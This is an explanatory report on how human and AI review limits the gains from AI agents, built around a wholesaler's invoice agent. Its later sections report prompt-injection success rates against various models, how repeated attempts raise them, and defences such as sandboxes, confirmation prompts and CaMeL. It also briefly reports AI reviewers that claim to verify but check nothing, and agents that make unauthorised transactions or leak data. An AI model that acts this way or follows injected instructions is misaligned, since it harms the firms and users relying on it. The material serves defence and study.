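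Lijo found that this exact pattern breaks down under other assumed search curves. A more robust result is that people who overestimate a model work faster and miss more errors. In the example, someone who thinks the model errs a tenth as often as it does saves about 12 minutes per draft, but the missed errors turn that saving into a net loss of 33.5 minutes. Someone who underestimates the model by the same factor loses only seven minutes.

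### The limit that review sets on speed

Some mistakes show up only after the clerk has reviewed the draft, and the clerk may then have to redo the work. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, a test of AI on professional tasks, consider an expert who asks a model for a draft, reviews it, and does the task by hand if the draft isn't good enough. If review takes *r* minutes, the expert accepts a share *a* of drafts, and the task takes *M* minutes by hand, the expected time with a single draft is

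$$T=r+(1-a)M$$

plus any time spent waiting for the draft. Entering an invoice by hand takes the clerk about five minutes, and reviewing one takes two:

| Drafts accepted | Time per invoice | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 5.5 minutes | 0.9 times |
| 90% | 2.5 minutes | 2 times |
| 99% | 2.05 minutes | 2.4 times |
| 100% | 2 minutes | 2.5 times |

The agent saves time only if the clerk accepts more than 40% of its drafts (*r*/*M*). Even a perfect, instant model could make the clerk at most 2.5 times as fast (*M*/*r*), because the clerk still reads every invoice. Lijo calculates a similar limit of about 3.7 times for the tasks in GDPval. The formula somewhat underestimates the time saved with weaker models, since correcting one account code is quicker than starting again, but this doesn't affect the limit.

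The firm can raise the ceiling only by making review faster or by letting some drafts through without review. In *The Checking Problem*, Ahuja (2026) estimated how much output could safely go unchecked in six kinds of document work at financial firms. When models gave only an answer, reviewers had to check everything because they couldn't tell which answers were doubtful. When the models also cited their sources and stated their confidence, reviewers needed to check only 49% of the output, starting with the least confident answers. This kept remaining errors within a 1% limit in 17 of 20 tests. If it worked as well for the wholesaler, the clerk would spend an average of about one minute per invoice, and the ceiling would rise to about five.

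Stated confidence doesn't always help, though. When models summarised real company filings, it was almost useless for telling right statements from wrong ones.

### When the clerk decides whether to check

The calculations so far treat the firm as a single decision-maker, but the clerk does the checking while the firm bears most of the loss. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification under AI*, model a worker who chooses what share *d* of tasks to give to an AI and how much effort *s* to put into checking. The chance that a task is done correctly is

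$$p=(1-d)\,p_w+d\,p_a+d\,(1-p_a)\,\phi(s)\,p_w$$

The first term covers tasks the worker does by hand, with success rate *p<sub>w</sub>*. The second covers tasks the AI gets right, with success rate *p<sub>a</sub>*. The last covers tasks where the AI makes an error, the worker notices it with probability *φ*(*s*), and the worker then successfully redoes the task by hand. The worker weighs the benefit of success against the effort of doing, checking and redoing tasks.

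In this model, if delegating one task is worthwhile, so is delegating every similar task. The worker therefore does everything by hand, delegates everything and checks it, or delegates everything without checking. A slight improvement in the AI can make the worker switch abruptly from one of these to another.

Suppose a clerk succeeds at 75% of difficult tasks by hand and is too poor at spotting the AI's errors for checking to be worth the effort. In the payoffs that Huang and colleagues use as an illustration, success rather than failure is worth 14 points to the worker and 26 to the employer. If doing a task by hand costs this clerk one point of effort, the clerk chooses as follows:

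| AI's success rate | Clerk's gain from delegating | Clerk's choice | Tasks done correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | −0.4 points | Work by hand | 75% |
| 70% | +0.3 points | Delegate without checking | 70% |
| 80% | +1.7 points | Delegate without checking | 80% |

When the AI's accuracy improves from 65% to 70%, the share of tasks done correctly falls from 75% to 70% because the clerk puts in less effort. The clerk judges the AI correctly but values the saved effort more than avoiding the extra failures, so the firm is worse off. Quality rises again once the AI is better than the clerk.

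Training clerks to check better can also backfire at first, because it may persuade them to delegate work to the AI before they can catch enough of its errors. Rewarding them for checking is safer if the firm can observe whether they check. For example, accounting software could record whether a clerk opened the invoice before approving the entry.

Huang and colleagues fitted the model to data from one clinician who read 38 sets of medical images. The clinician matched the experts' diagnoses in 45% of cases when working alone and 40% when using AI, but took about a third less time with AI. Because the data come from a single clinician, they illustrate how to apply the model but don't show how common this pattern is.

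The switches may also be less abrupt in practice. Huang and colleagues show that if each increase in delegation costs the worker more than the last, the worker delegates gradually. Clerks also differ in skill, so a firm with 50 of them could change gradually even if each clerk switched abruptly.

### The cost to automate and the cost to verify

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, extend the problem to the whole economy. They give each task a cost to automate, *c<sub>A</sub>*, and a cost to verify, *c<sub>H</sub>*:

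$$c_A=\frac{H}{K\,(A+D)},\qquad c_H=\frac{w\,t}{S}$$

Here *H* is the complexity of the task, *K* is computing power, *A* is public knowledge, and *D* is private data. For verification, *w* is the checker's wage, *S* is the checker's experience, and *t* is the time until the true result becomes known. This time varies by error: an underpaid supplier complains within weeks, but a wrong tax code may go unnoticed until an audit years later. Doubling computing power halves the cost to automate a task but does not change the cost to verify it.

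A firm uses AI for a task when *c<sub>A</sub>* is below the human wage, and can afford to check the result when *c<sub>H</sub>* is within its budget. Catalini and colleagues define the "measurability gap" as the share of tasks that AI can do more cheaply than people, minus the share that people can afford to check. If AI can do 60% of tasks more cheaply and people can afford to check 50%, the gap is 10 percentage points. If better AI raises the first share to 80% and the second stays at 50%, the gap grows to 30 points.

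The gap is only a minimum for how much AI work may go unchecked. With the original figures, AI can do 60 of every 100 tasks. People might be able to check 50 of those 60, or only 10 if the other tasks they can check are ones AI can't do. The unchecked share could therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50% of all tasks.

Hiring more experienced checkers doesn't necessarily lower the cost of checking, because their pay may rise faster than their speed. If an expert with four times the experience checks four times as fast but earns eight times as much, each check costs twice as much. Catalini and colleagues therefore expect firms to use experts mainly where mistakes are expensive for the firm, and to check samples of the rest. Firms have less reason to check where other people bear the losses.

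They also expect firms to train fewer future experts, because AI is taking over the junior work in which people learn to recognise mistakes. In the model that Xu, Hou and colleagues (2025) present in *Generative AI and Organizational Structure in the Knowledge Economy*, people can check only work they understand, so a firm that automates junior tasks should hire fewer but more knowledgeable juniors. The wholesaler would still need someone who knows the freight codes after the agent takes over the typing.

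The forecast of a widening gap depends on the assumption that human time will continue to limit checking. A good tool can shorten the time a person needs to check an invoice, though MIT Sloan's *In tomorrow’s AI economy, what’s the role of humans?* (2026) describes the time a person needs to check work as fixed by biology. Catalini and colleagues accept that such tools could narrow the gap, and they don't estimate its size from data.

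### One check for several steps

Better AI may also reduce the number of checks. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, model work as a sequence of steps. When an AI does several steps in a row, a person checks only the final result and, if it's wrong, has the AI try again. If each attempt takes the person *t* minutes to manage and check, and the AI gets step *i* right with probability *q<sub>i</sub>*, the expected time is

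$$T=\frac{t}{q_1q_2\cdots q_n}$$

Suppose the agent reads an invoice, matches it with an order and enters the bill, and each check takes two minutes. The alternatives are to check after every step, to check only at the end, or to have the clerk do all three steps by hand in five minutes:

| Success rate per step | Check after every step | Check once at the end |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12 minutes | 16 minutes |
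| 70% | 8.6 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
| 90% | 6.7 minutes | 2.7 minutes |
| 99% | 6.1 minutes | 2.1 minutes |

Checking every step is always slower than working by hand. Checking once is faster when the success rate is above about 74%, which gives the firm a reason to hand over all three steps together. Improvements in the success rate therefore change nothing until it reaches that point, and further gains just above it save a lot of time.

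Demirer and colleagues give an example in which this also changes who does the job. A firm has two steps, one that needs a skilled worker and one that is slow but simple. As AI quality rises from 0.25 to 0.77 on a scale from 0 to 1, the firm's cost falls gradually from 18 to 12.5. Above 0.77, the firm does best by giving both steps to the AI and having a single, less-skilled worker check the result, and its cost falls steeply towards 2. Steady progress in AI can therefore cause a sudden reorganisation, even if the cost of each check stays the same.

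The order of the steps also affects how long checking takes. Suppose a job has ten steps that each take five minutes by hand, and the AI is perfect at five of them and nearly useless at the other five. If the two kinds of step alternate, the person has to check each of the AI's steps separately, at a minute each, and the job takes 30 minutes. If the AI's five steps come in a row, a single one-minute check covers them all, and the job takes 26 minutes.

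Demirer and colleagues found some support for this in US job descriptions and records of Claude use. Steps done by AI tended to be next to one another, and people used AI for a given kind of step more often in occupations where AI also did the neighbouring steps. However, a GPT model had ordered each job's steps, and neighbouring steps may share other features that make them suitable for AI.

The model also underestimates how much checking long chains need, because it assumes that one check at the end reveals a mistake in any step and takes no longer for a longer chain. If the agent matches an invoice with the wrong order, the resulting bill can look normal, so the clerk may have to open the order as well. The formula also treats each attempt as independent, but an agent that misreads a blurred invoice once is likely to misread it again.

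### AI that checks AI

One objection to all these models is that people needn't do the checking. Some work can be tested exactly and cheaply. A computer can check a formal mathematical proof, and game hobbyists can compare rebuilt code with the original byte by byte. Catalini and colleagues accept that AI can safely do such work even when nobody understands how it found the answer. At the wholesaler, a short program can confirm that an invoice adds up and that its number hasn't appeared before. A more capable model could write such tests, which would make checking cheaper as capability rises.

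Checking work that has no exact answer takes judgement, and a second AI can supply some of it. When GDPval's automated grader compared pieces of professional work, it agreed with human experts 66% of the time, while the experts agreed with one another 71% of the time. An AI reviewer may therefore agree with experts on such work nearly as often as another expert would.

How much a second AI helps depends on whether it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose the checker shares a proportion *ρ* of the worker's errors, and so always misses them, and also misses a proportion *m* of the rest. The share of entries that are still wrong after the check is

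$$e\,\bigl(\rho+(1-\rho)\,m\bigr)$$

If the invoice agent gets 1% of entries wrong, or 20 a month, and the checker has none of the same blind spots but misses 5% of errors, one error a month gets through. If 20% of the agent's errors fall in blind spots the checker shares, almost five get through. Adding more checkers with the same blind spots can't reduce this below four, because they would all miss the same four errors.

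Even so, an AI checker with shared errors can be good value. Suppose it also wrongly flags 2% of the correct entries. The clerk then looks at about 55 flagged invoices a month instead of 2,000. Assuming the clerk resolves all of these correctly and the AI costs almost nothing to run, the monthly costs of checking and missed errors are:

| Method | Missed error costs $150 | Missed error costs $2,000 |
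|---|---|---|
| No checking | $3,000 | $40,000 |
| Clerk checks everything | $2,300 | $6,000 |
| AI checks, clerk looks at flagged entries | $775 | $9,655 |

The AI checker is the cheapest choice for entering invoices, but the clerk is cheaper once the agent can release payments. The AI checker and the clerk cost the same when a missed error costs about $700. If the AI checker never made the same errors as the agent, it would be cheaper than the clerk in both cases, so the firm needs to measure how often their errors match before it replaces the clerk.

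A model that checks its own work is likely to repeat many of its errors. In Ahuja's tests, having the model reread its answers against the source took 2.3 times as long as a plain answer and produced no detectable gain in accuracy. The share of answers that people had to review fell only from 49% to 44%, and errors stayed within the limit in 16 of 20 tests, compared with 17 without rereading. These differences are too small to show that rereading does harm, but a firm has little reason to rely on it.

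AI reviewers can also miss errors that they are able to find. Lijo asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to review financial briefs, planted a wrong figure in some of them, and let the model look up each figure in the company's accounts. In one test, 30% of the briefs contained an error. When the reviewer had the correct rate, it caught every error. When Lijo told it that the rate was 3%, it usually looked up nothing, and 22.5% of the briefs still contained a wrong figure after review. An instruction to treat the 3% claim as unverified made little difference. In 26 of 40 reviews, the model described the claim as unverified and then checked nothing.

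Every reviewer that looked up a line exposing the error corrected it. Reviewers missed the error when they trusted the brief without checking it, which a firm could fix by requiring them to look up every figure. But planted errors are a poor test of whether the reviewer shares the writer's blind spots, because the model that wrote the brief didn't make them.

Using a model from another developer may reduce the overlap, but it can't supply a fact that neither model has. If only the finance manager knows about the dispute with the packaging company, both the agent and its checker will approve the bill. A checker with access to the manager's list of payments on hold could catch the mistake, even if it's less capable than the agent.

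## Measurements of review time and missed errors

The wholesaler's clerk's two minutes per invoice is an invented figure. Measured figures usually come from GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Patwardhan and colleagues collected tasks from people in 44 occupations. On a subset of 220 tasks, an expert needs an average of 404 minutes to do the task and 109 minutes to review a finished version.

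Both figures are approximate. The 404 minutes are the experts' own estimates, which other professionals checked. The 109 minutes are grading time, used as a substitute for review time. Graders ranked two or more unlabelled pieces of work and justified their rankings, which takes longer than reading one draft. But they had less to lose from a missed mistake than someone about to send the work to a client, so real review could take more or less time.

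Patwardhan and colleagues used these times to estimate the gain from their draft-and-review method, in which the expert accepts a draft only if it is better than a human expert's work:

| Model | Drafts rated better than the expert's | Speed with one draft | Speed with repeated drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 0.87 times | 0.46 times |
| o4-mini | 29.1% | 1.02 times | 1.06 times |
| o3 | 35.2% | 1.08 times | 1.28 times |
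| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.12 times | 1.39 times |

GPT-5 wrote its drafts 90 times as fast as the experts worked, but reviewing and redoing them used up nearly all of that advantage. The improvement from GPT-4o to GPT-5 comes almost entirely from better drafts. The calculation uses the same review time, 109 minutes, for every model, so it can't show whether a better draft is also quicker to review.

The gain of 1.12 times is probably too low, because it is calculated as if an expert starts again even when a draft is usable. Lijo instead varies the time spent fixing a rejected draft from zero to the time for a complete redo, which gives a gain of 1.12 to 3.56 times for GPT-5. The top of that range is just below the limit of about 3.7 times (404/109) for instant, perfect drafts.

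GDPval's data narrow this range. When other experts re-rated the GPT-5 drafts that had lost, about 29% of their ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", which corresponds to at most 18% of all drafts. If experts redid only that many, they would work about 2.2 times as fast as without AI. With a newer model whose drafts were instant and acceptable 90% of the time, they would work 2.7 times as fast, so better drafts can still save a lot of time.

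### A company that doubled its output

Programmers' work leaves more detailed records. A developer usually submits a proposed code change, called a pull request, for a colleague to review before it joins the main code. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers there and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

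| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The company reached its goal in the tenth month. After allowing for factors that affected everyone in the same month, He and colleagues estimate that AI made developers about 1.46 times as productive by this measure. The median code change grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers weren't just splitting their work into smaller pieces.

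Pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, so each reviewer had twice as many to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on only about three a month, but approved twice as many as before without comment. The company handled the extra work mainly through AI reviewers and these approvals without comment.

Even so, the share of changes that developers later reversed didn't rise. This is some evidence that the company had been reviewing more than it needed to, or that AI reviewers caught what people used to catch. But this measure counts only problems that somebody notices and chooses to fix by undoing the change. It misses faults that developers fix in other ways, and code that gradually becomes harder to maintain. He and colleagues conclude that quality didn't drop suddenly, but they can't rule out a slower decline.

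After the first human review, AI-written changes also took about 20% longer to be merged into the main code than the same developer's other changes, after adjusting for size. They received slightly more comments but did not go through more rounds of revision. The changes the company labeled as AI-written may differ in difficulty from the others, so AI may not have caused the whole delay.

Adopting AI raised output by 44% in code repositories created since 2022 and by 12% in older ones, though the smaller increase could have been chance. Between July 2025 and April 2026, the bill for Claude Code rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month, and the cost per pull request rose more than tenfold, even though the price of a given level of capability was falling.

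### From written code to released software

A finished code change needs more work before it becomes a product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because by the time of adoption many apparent non-users were probably using AI privately.

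Developers who used autocomplete, interactive agents and agents that work alone saved 180% more code changes than they would have without AI, but worked on only 50% more projects and published only 30% more releases. Autocomplete alone raised code changes by 36% and releases by 10%. Newer tools have therefore led to more finished software, but the gap between the increase in code changes and the increase in releases has widened.

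Demirer, Musolff and Yang explain this gap by treating AI's output and later human work as poor substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean that neither could replace the other at all. A simplified version of their model, with equal weights, is

$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Here *Y* is finished output, *X* is the amount of code and *H* is the human work that follows. All three start at 1. If AI doubles the code and the human work stays the same, finished output rises by 21%. Unlimited code would raise it by 26%.

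Review is probably part of that human work, but the study doesn't measure it separately. Someone also has to test the software and decide what is worth releasing, and the owner of a hobby project may not want to release it more often. Lack of demand may be another limit. The number of new apps rose on most of the four marketplaces the study covered, but people's total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of them.

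### More review at 655 firms

Chen and Stratton, two Harvard researchers, measured review itself. As Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, reports, they analysed the records of about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms up to August 2026. After firms adopted coding agents:

- pull requests rose by 36%
- the time from submission to approval rose by 56%
- the labour spent on review rose by 43%, while the labour spent on coding fell by 23%
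- completed tasks rose by 14%, a borderline result
- bug reports per developer didn't change significantly.

Unlike the company that He and colleagues studied, these firms responded by moving people from writing code to reviewing it. Woodruff points out that firms that pay for detailed engineering records may be unusually careful. Extra reviewers are hard to find, because people who already knew the code did 83% of the reviews. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises 58% by 2031 if review stays at its current pace, and 341% if review speeds up as fast as coding.

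By March 2026, about 80% of the firms used some form of AI review, but AI did only 10.8% of the reviews, according to *Les agents IA de codage produisent plus de code*, an article on an earlier version of the research.

*Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 24 people and a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company. Although 68% said AI made reviewing faster, those who used it had no less trouble keeping up with pull requests than those who didn't. The tools may still help, because the people with the most to review may be the most likely to use them. The tools also create some extra checking, since 89% of developers said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid.

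### METR's trials of experienced developers

These studies compare people who chose when to use AI. In early 2025, METR ran a randomised trial. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks, and METR randomly chose which ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39%). The developers misjudged AI's effect on their own speed by about 40 percentage points.

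Lijo reanalysed the data and found that AI added about 24% to total hours, compared with 19% for a typical task. Each developer did each task only once, so the data can't show how often AI helped. It could have helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of tasks. After a colleague's review, developers spent an average of 14.9 minutes fixing AI-assisted work and 9.7 minutes fixing work done without AI, but this difference may be due to chance.

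The slowdown is now out of date. In a second trial in late 2025, METR estimated that AI cut task time by 18% for developers returning from the first trial and by 4% for new ones, though both confidence intervals included zero. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) put the speedup at 6% across the whole sample. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30 to 50% of developers held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI.

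By spring 2026, technical workers in a METR survey of 349 people reported a median threefold gain in speed but only a 1.4- to 2-fold gain in the value of their work. METR's own staff, who knew how wrong the developers in the first trial had been, reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR separately analyzed seven staff members' work with Claude Code and estimated time savings of 1.5 to 13 times, which it treats as a rough upper limit.

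METR also labelled screen recordings from the first trial and found that, on tasks where developers could use AI, they spent roughly 9% of their time reviewing its output. Because those developers misjudged their own speed so badly, the wholesaler should time the work, including later corrections to entries, rather than rely on the clerk's impression of how much time the agent saves.

### Errors that people don't catch

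Review time means little without knowing how many errors the reviewer missed, and most of these studies didn't measure that. An experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues, which Lijo reanalyses, shows what can happen when a model is wrong and gives no warning. The researchers gave consultants a business problem that looked ordinary but that they had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly:

| Consultants | Correct answers | Average time |
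|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 84.5% | 37.7 minutes |
| With GPT-4 | 70.6% | 30.9 minutes |
| With GPT-4 and an overview of prompting | 60.0% | 26.2 minutes |

The consultants with the prompting overview saved 11.5 minutes each but were wrong 24.5 percentage points more often. By Lijo's calculation, AI was worth using on this problem only if correcting a wrong answer later took less than about 47 minutes. A current model would probably solve the problem that GPT-4 failed, but consultants could go wrong in the same way on a harder one.

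Expert reviewers also miss errors that they could find with a simple search. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites an estimate that about one in 20 papers accepted after peer review at two computer science conferences in 2025 had at least two references that an AI had probably invented. The reviewers probably hadn't looked up the references, which is a different problem from checking them and missing the mistake.

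The remedy depends on which of these is happening. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) summarises research in which people checked AI output more carefully when checking took less effort or when they could see the consequences of an error more clearly. Most such research concerns AI suggestions, and researchers have rarely tested whether the findings apply to agents that act on their own.

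More accurate models may also make errors harder to catch, because people tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Psychologists have found this effect in laboratory searches that resemble baggage screening, but it's unclear how strongly it affects people who check AI output at work.

For the wholesaler, even a large effect wouldn't cancel out the benefit of a better model. If the agent makes 20 errors a month and the clerk catches 90% of them, two get through. If a better agent makes only two and the clerk, now bored, catches half, one gets through. The clerk would have to miss both errors for the result to be as bad as before. The clerk's lapses matter more if the firm has also let the better agent release payments.

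AI reviewers also miss errors. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) tested AI reviewers on work containing planted errors. Even the combined findings of different models matched only 57% of the errors, although the automatic matching may have overlooked some that the reviewers found.

At the largest scale, a company has to rely almost entirely on automatic filters for monitoring. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's published figures that the company's monitoring systems flag about 100,000 records of AI activity a week, of which staff read about 50. Those 50 are at most about one in a million of all the records. The systems look for bad behaviour rather than ordinary mistakes, so these figures don't show how much of the agents' work goes unchecked.

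### Whether review has become faster

The available measurements don't show that people review a given piece of work faster as models improve. For code, review time per change has risen. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) cites 2025 data from the software company Faros AI, in which review took 91% longer in teams that used AI heavily. TechRadar's *AI agents are great at writing new code* reports that review time rose by 49%, from 7.0 days to 10.5, in the earlier version of Chen and Stratton's study, which used data to March 2026. In the later version, with data to August, it rose by 56%. These figures include time spent waiting for a reviewer, and the sample of firms changed between versions, so they don't prove that newer models make review slower.

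The average size of a change in the Faros AI data also grew by 154%, so review time per line fell by about a quarter (1.91/2.54 ≈ 0.75). The code may have been easier to read, or people may have read it less carefully. Evidence from elsewhere suggests less careful reading. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Human reviewers' comments per 1,000 lines fell, and people reviewed AI-written changes less often than other changes, by a median of 8.1 percentage points.

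Better models could still make review faster by explaining their work more clearly. *Resolving AdaBoost Cycling with LLMs* (2026) describes a mathematics project that used GPT-5.4 Pro. Checking the solution took longer than producing it, mainly because the model's explanation had gaps and ambiguities. A clearer or computer-checkable proof would have removed much of that work.

No study cited here timed the same people reviewing comparable work from older and newer models. He et al. tried to separate the effects of three model releases on output, but a made-up release date appeared to have as large an effect as the real ones. The wholesaler could run its own test by having two versions of the agent enter the same old invoices, planting the same errors in both sets of entries, and splitting each set between two clerks who don't know which version made which entries. It would then need to record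 how long the clerks took and how many planted errors they found.

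## Security tests and incidents involving agents with broad permissions

Having a clerk look for planted errors prepares the wholesaler for accidents. The wholesaler also has to prepare for deliberate attacks on its agent, because anyone who can email it an invoice can give the agent text to read.

The invoice agent is useful because it reads messages from outside, looks things up in private records, and acts on what it finds. An attacker can reach the agent through the messages, steal the records, and use the agent's ability to act to move money or data out of the firm. Removing any of these capabilities would make the agent much safer, but without access to suppliers' emails it would have no invoices to enter, and without write access to the accounts the clerk would still have to enter them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 warns that prompt injection is especially dangerous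 when a model can both see private data and act for the user.

Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives a clerk's request and a supplier's invoice as one run of text and has to distinguish instructions from data. An ordinary accounting program treats everything on an invoice as data. The attack is also easy to repeat, because text planted on one public web page can affect every agent that reads the page, and the attacker doesn't need to know which businesses use those agents.

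### Attack rates from 2025 to 2026

Developers measure the risk by planting malicious instructions in test pages and emails and counting how many the agent follows. Anthropic announced its browser agent, Claude for Chrome, in August 2025. Willison (2025) noted that 23.6% of attacks had succeeded across 123 test cases when the agent worked autonomously without added defences. Later that year, Anthropic reported attack success rates of 8.0% for Claude Opus 4.5 alone and 1.4% with improved safeguards, against an attacker that combined several known techniques.

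The Opus 5 system card, from July 2026, used a harder browser test. Professional attackers wrote the injections for 129 scenarios, and each model faced ten attempts per scenario:

| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Scenarios broken at least once | Successful attempts, "auto mode" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 | 0% |
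| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 | 0% |

Auto mode adds two automatic checks. One inspects what the agent is about to read, and the other blocks dangerous actions, so an attack has to get past both.

Attacks succeed less often against newer models, but more capable models aren't reliably harder to attack. Attacks succeeded 32 times as often against Mythos 5 as against Sonnet 5, though Mythos 5 is much more capable. Among OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, however, the most capable, Sol, was the hardest to attack. On a benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 20% of the time against Sol, 30% against Terra and 44% against Luna.

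Training against attacks probably matters more than general ability. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes training the model against an automated attacker. Attacks from a larger Gray Swan set succeeded within 15 attempts 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 27.0% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. On the smaller set, the rate for Opus 5 was 2.0%, so OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest figures aren't directly comparable. Claude Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test reported in its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026).

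A weak model can also look safe because it can't carry out the attacker's instructions. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) found that attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and 24.6% of the time against the more capable Gemini 2.5 Pro. But Flash Lite completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks, compared with 76% for Pro.

How an agent accesses software can affect security as much as the choice of model. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts against Claude Opus 4.6 failed in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated software through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the chance of at least one success within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. In spring 2026, VentureBeat compared what four developers had published and found no injection results for Google's Gemini 3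 models, so buyers could not compare their resistance with that of the other developers' models.

### Small rates and large numbers

An attacker who fails can usually try again. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that a single strong attack on that model succeeded 4.7% of the time. The chance of at least one success rose to 33.6% after ten attempts and 63% after 100. If attempts were independent, those rates would have been 38% and 99%. The measured rates were lower probably because attacks almost always fail in some scenarios and succeed within a few attempts in others.

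Suppose one in 1,000 of the wholesaler's invoices contains an attack, or 24 a year. If each attack has a 3.7% chance of succeeding, the chance of at least one success in a year is about 60%. That falls to about 5% if each has a 0.2% chance, the rate for a single attempt against Opus 5 on Gray Swan's benchmark. A finance manager might accept that risk. But a software company with 100,000 such customers would see 2.4 million attacks a year, and about 4,800 would succeed even at the lower rate.

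The zeros in the browser test are less reassuring than they look because the ten attempts on each scenario aren't independent. By the rule the wholesaler used for invoices, 1,290 independent failures would put the true success rate below about 0.23% with 95% confidence (3/1,290), but 129 independent scenarios would only put it below 2.3%. On the other hand, Anthropic's test attackers had many tries and sometimes optimised their attacks against the test itself. Real attackers seldom know exactly how a firm has set up its agent, and repeated failures may give them away.

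### What least privilege costs

A firm can also limit what a successful attack achieves by giving the agent only the access it needs. This takes several kinds of work:

| Measure | What it does | What the wholesaler pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Separate account | Keeps the agent from having all the clerk's rights | Another licence, and someone to update its rights |
| Sandbox (an isolated computer that reaches only approved sites) | Keeps a hijacked agent away from other systems | Set-up, and a change whenever a supplier moves its invoices to a new site |
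| Narrower tools | Let the agent draft a bill but not edit bank details | A developer's time, and a clerk to handle excluded cases |
| Logs | Let staff trace and undo what the agent did | Storage, and someone to read them |
| Confirmation prompts | Stop a risky action until a person agrees | The clerk's time for every request |

Much of this advice dates from the first computer-use agents. Willison quotes Anthropic's 2024 recommendations, which included running the agent in a dedicated virtual machine, limiting its access to data, restricting it to approved websites and having a person oversee sensitive tasks. AI developers now supply more of the safeguards themselves. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic has released an open-source sandbox that customers' security teams can audit and a program that screens a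 coding agent's actions before they run.

A more capable model could probably do more of the set-up, for example by reading a month of logs and proposing the smallest set of rights that would have been enough. The finance manager would still have to decide whether the agent may edit bank details. If the bank offers only full logins, the firm can't create a limited account however much it spends, and the agent gets the same rights as the clerk.

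### Asking the clerk to confirm

Confirmation prompts are easy to add, and they can work well. OpenAI tested its models on workplace tasks with ambiguous instructions and confusing permissions, first without and then with a policy that told them when to stop and ask the user:

| Outcome | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Any harmful outcome, without the policy | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Any harmful outcome, with the policy | 8.0% | 3.0% |
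| Unauthorised transaction, without the policy | 38.0% | 6.8% |
| Unauthorised transaction, with the policy | 7.4% | 4.3% |

The policy prevented 10.8 harmful outcomes per 100 tasks with the older model but only 0.4 with the newer one, so a firm that upgrades might reasonably ask for fewer confirmations. The policy made no real difference to how often GPT-6 Astra leaked private data (4.3% without it and 4.5% with it), so the firm would need another defence against leaks.

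Prompts also work only if someone reads them. People who approve harmless requests all day tend to stop checking them, a problem known as approval fatigue. Code review is a comparable task. At the software company that He and colleagues studied, the typical reviewer approved twice as many changes without comment when the workload per reviewer doubled. Those reviewers were engineers checking their colleagues' code, and a clerk answering a yes-or-no prompt has even less reason to pause. A safer agent could make approval fatigue worse, because the clerk would almost never see a request worth refusing.

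Asking for approval less often can therefore stop more attacks. Suppose the wholesaler's agent asks before each of its 2,000 monthly entries, and the clerk, clicking automatically, stops 30% of the harmful ones. If the agent asked only about payments and changes to bank details, perhaps 20 times a month, the clerk might stop 90% of the harmful requests. If those actions accounted for 90% of the possible harm, the clerk would prevent 81% of the total (0.9 × 0.9). At ten seconds a prompt and $30 an hour, the checks would also cost less than $2 a month instead of $167.

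Automatic screening can replace many of the remaining approval prompts. In Anthropic's browser test, auto mode let through at most one attack in 1,290 for any model, without asking a person about each action.

### CaMeL: security by separating plans from data

Screening and training only make an attack less likely to succeed. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, is a design that rules out one kind of attack altogether. Applied to the wholesaler, it would work like this:

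1. A planning model reads the clerk's request, but none of the invoices, and writes a short program: open each invoice, extract the supplier and amount, create a draft bill.
2. A second model, which has no tools, reads each invoice and returns the values the program needs.
3. An interpreter runs the program. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, it labels every value with where it came from and who may read it.
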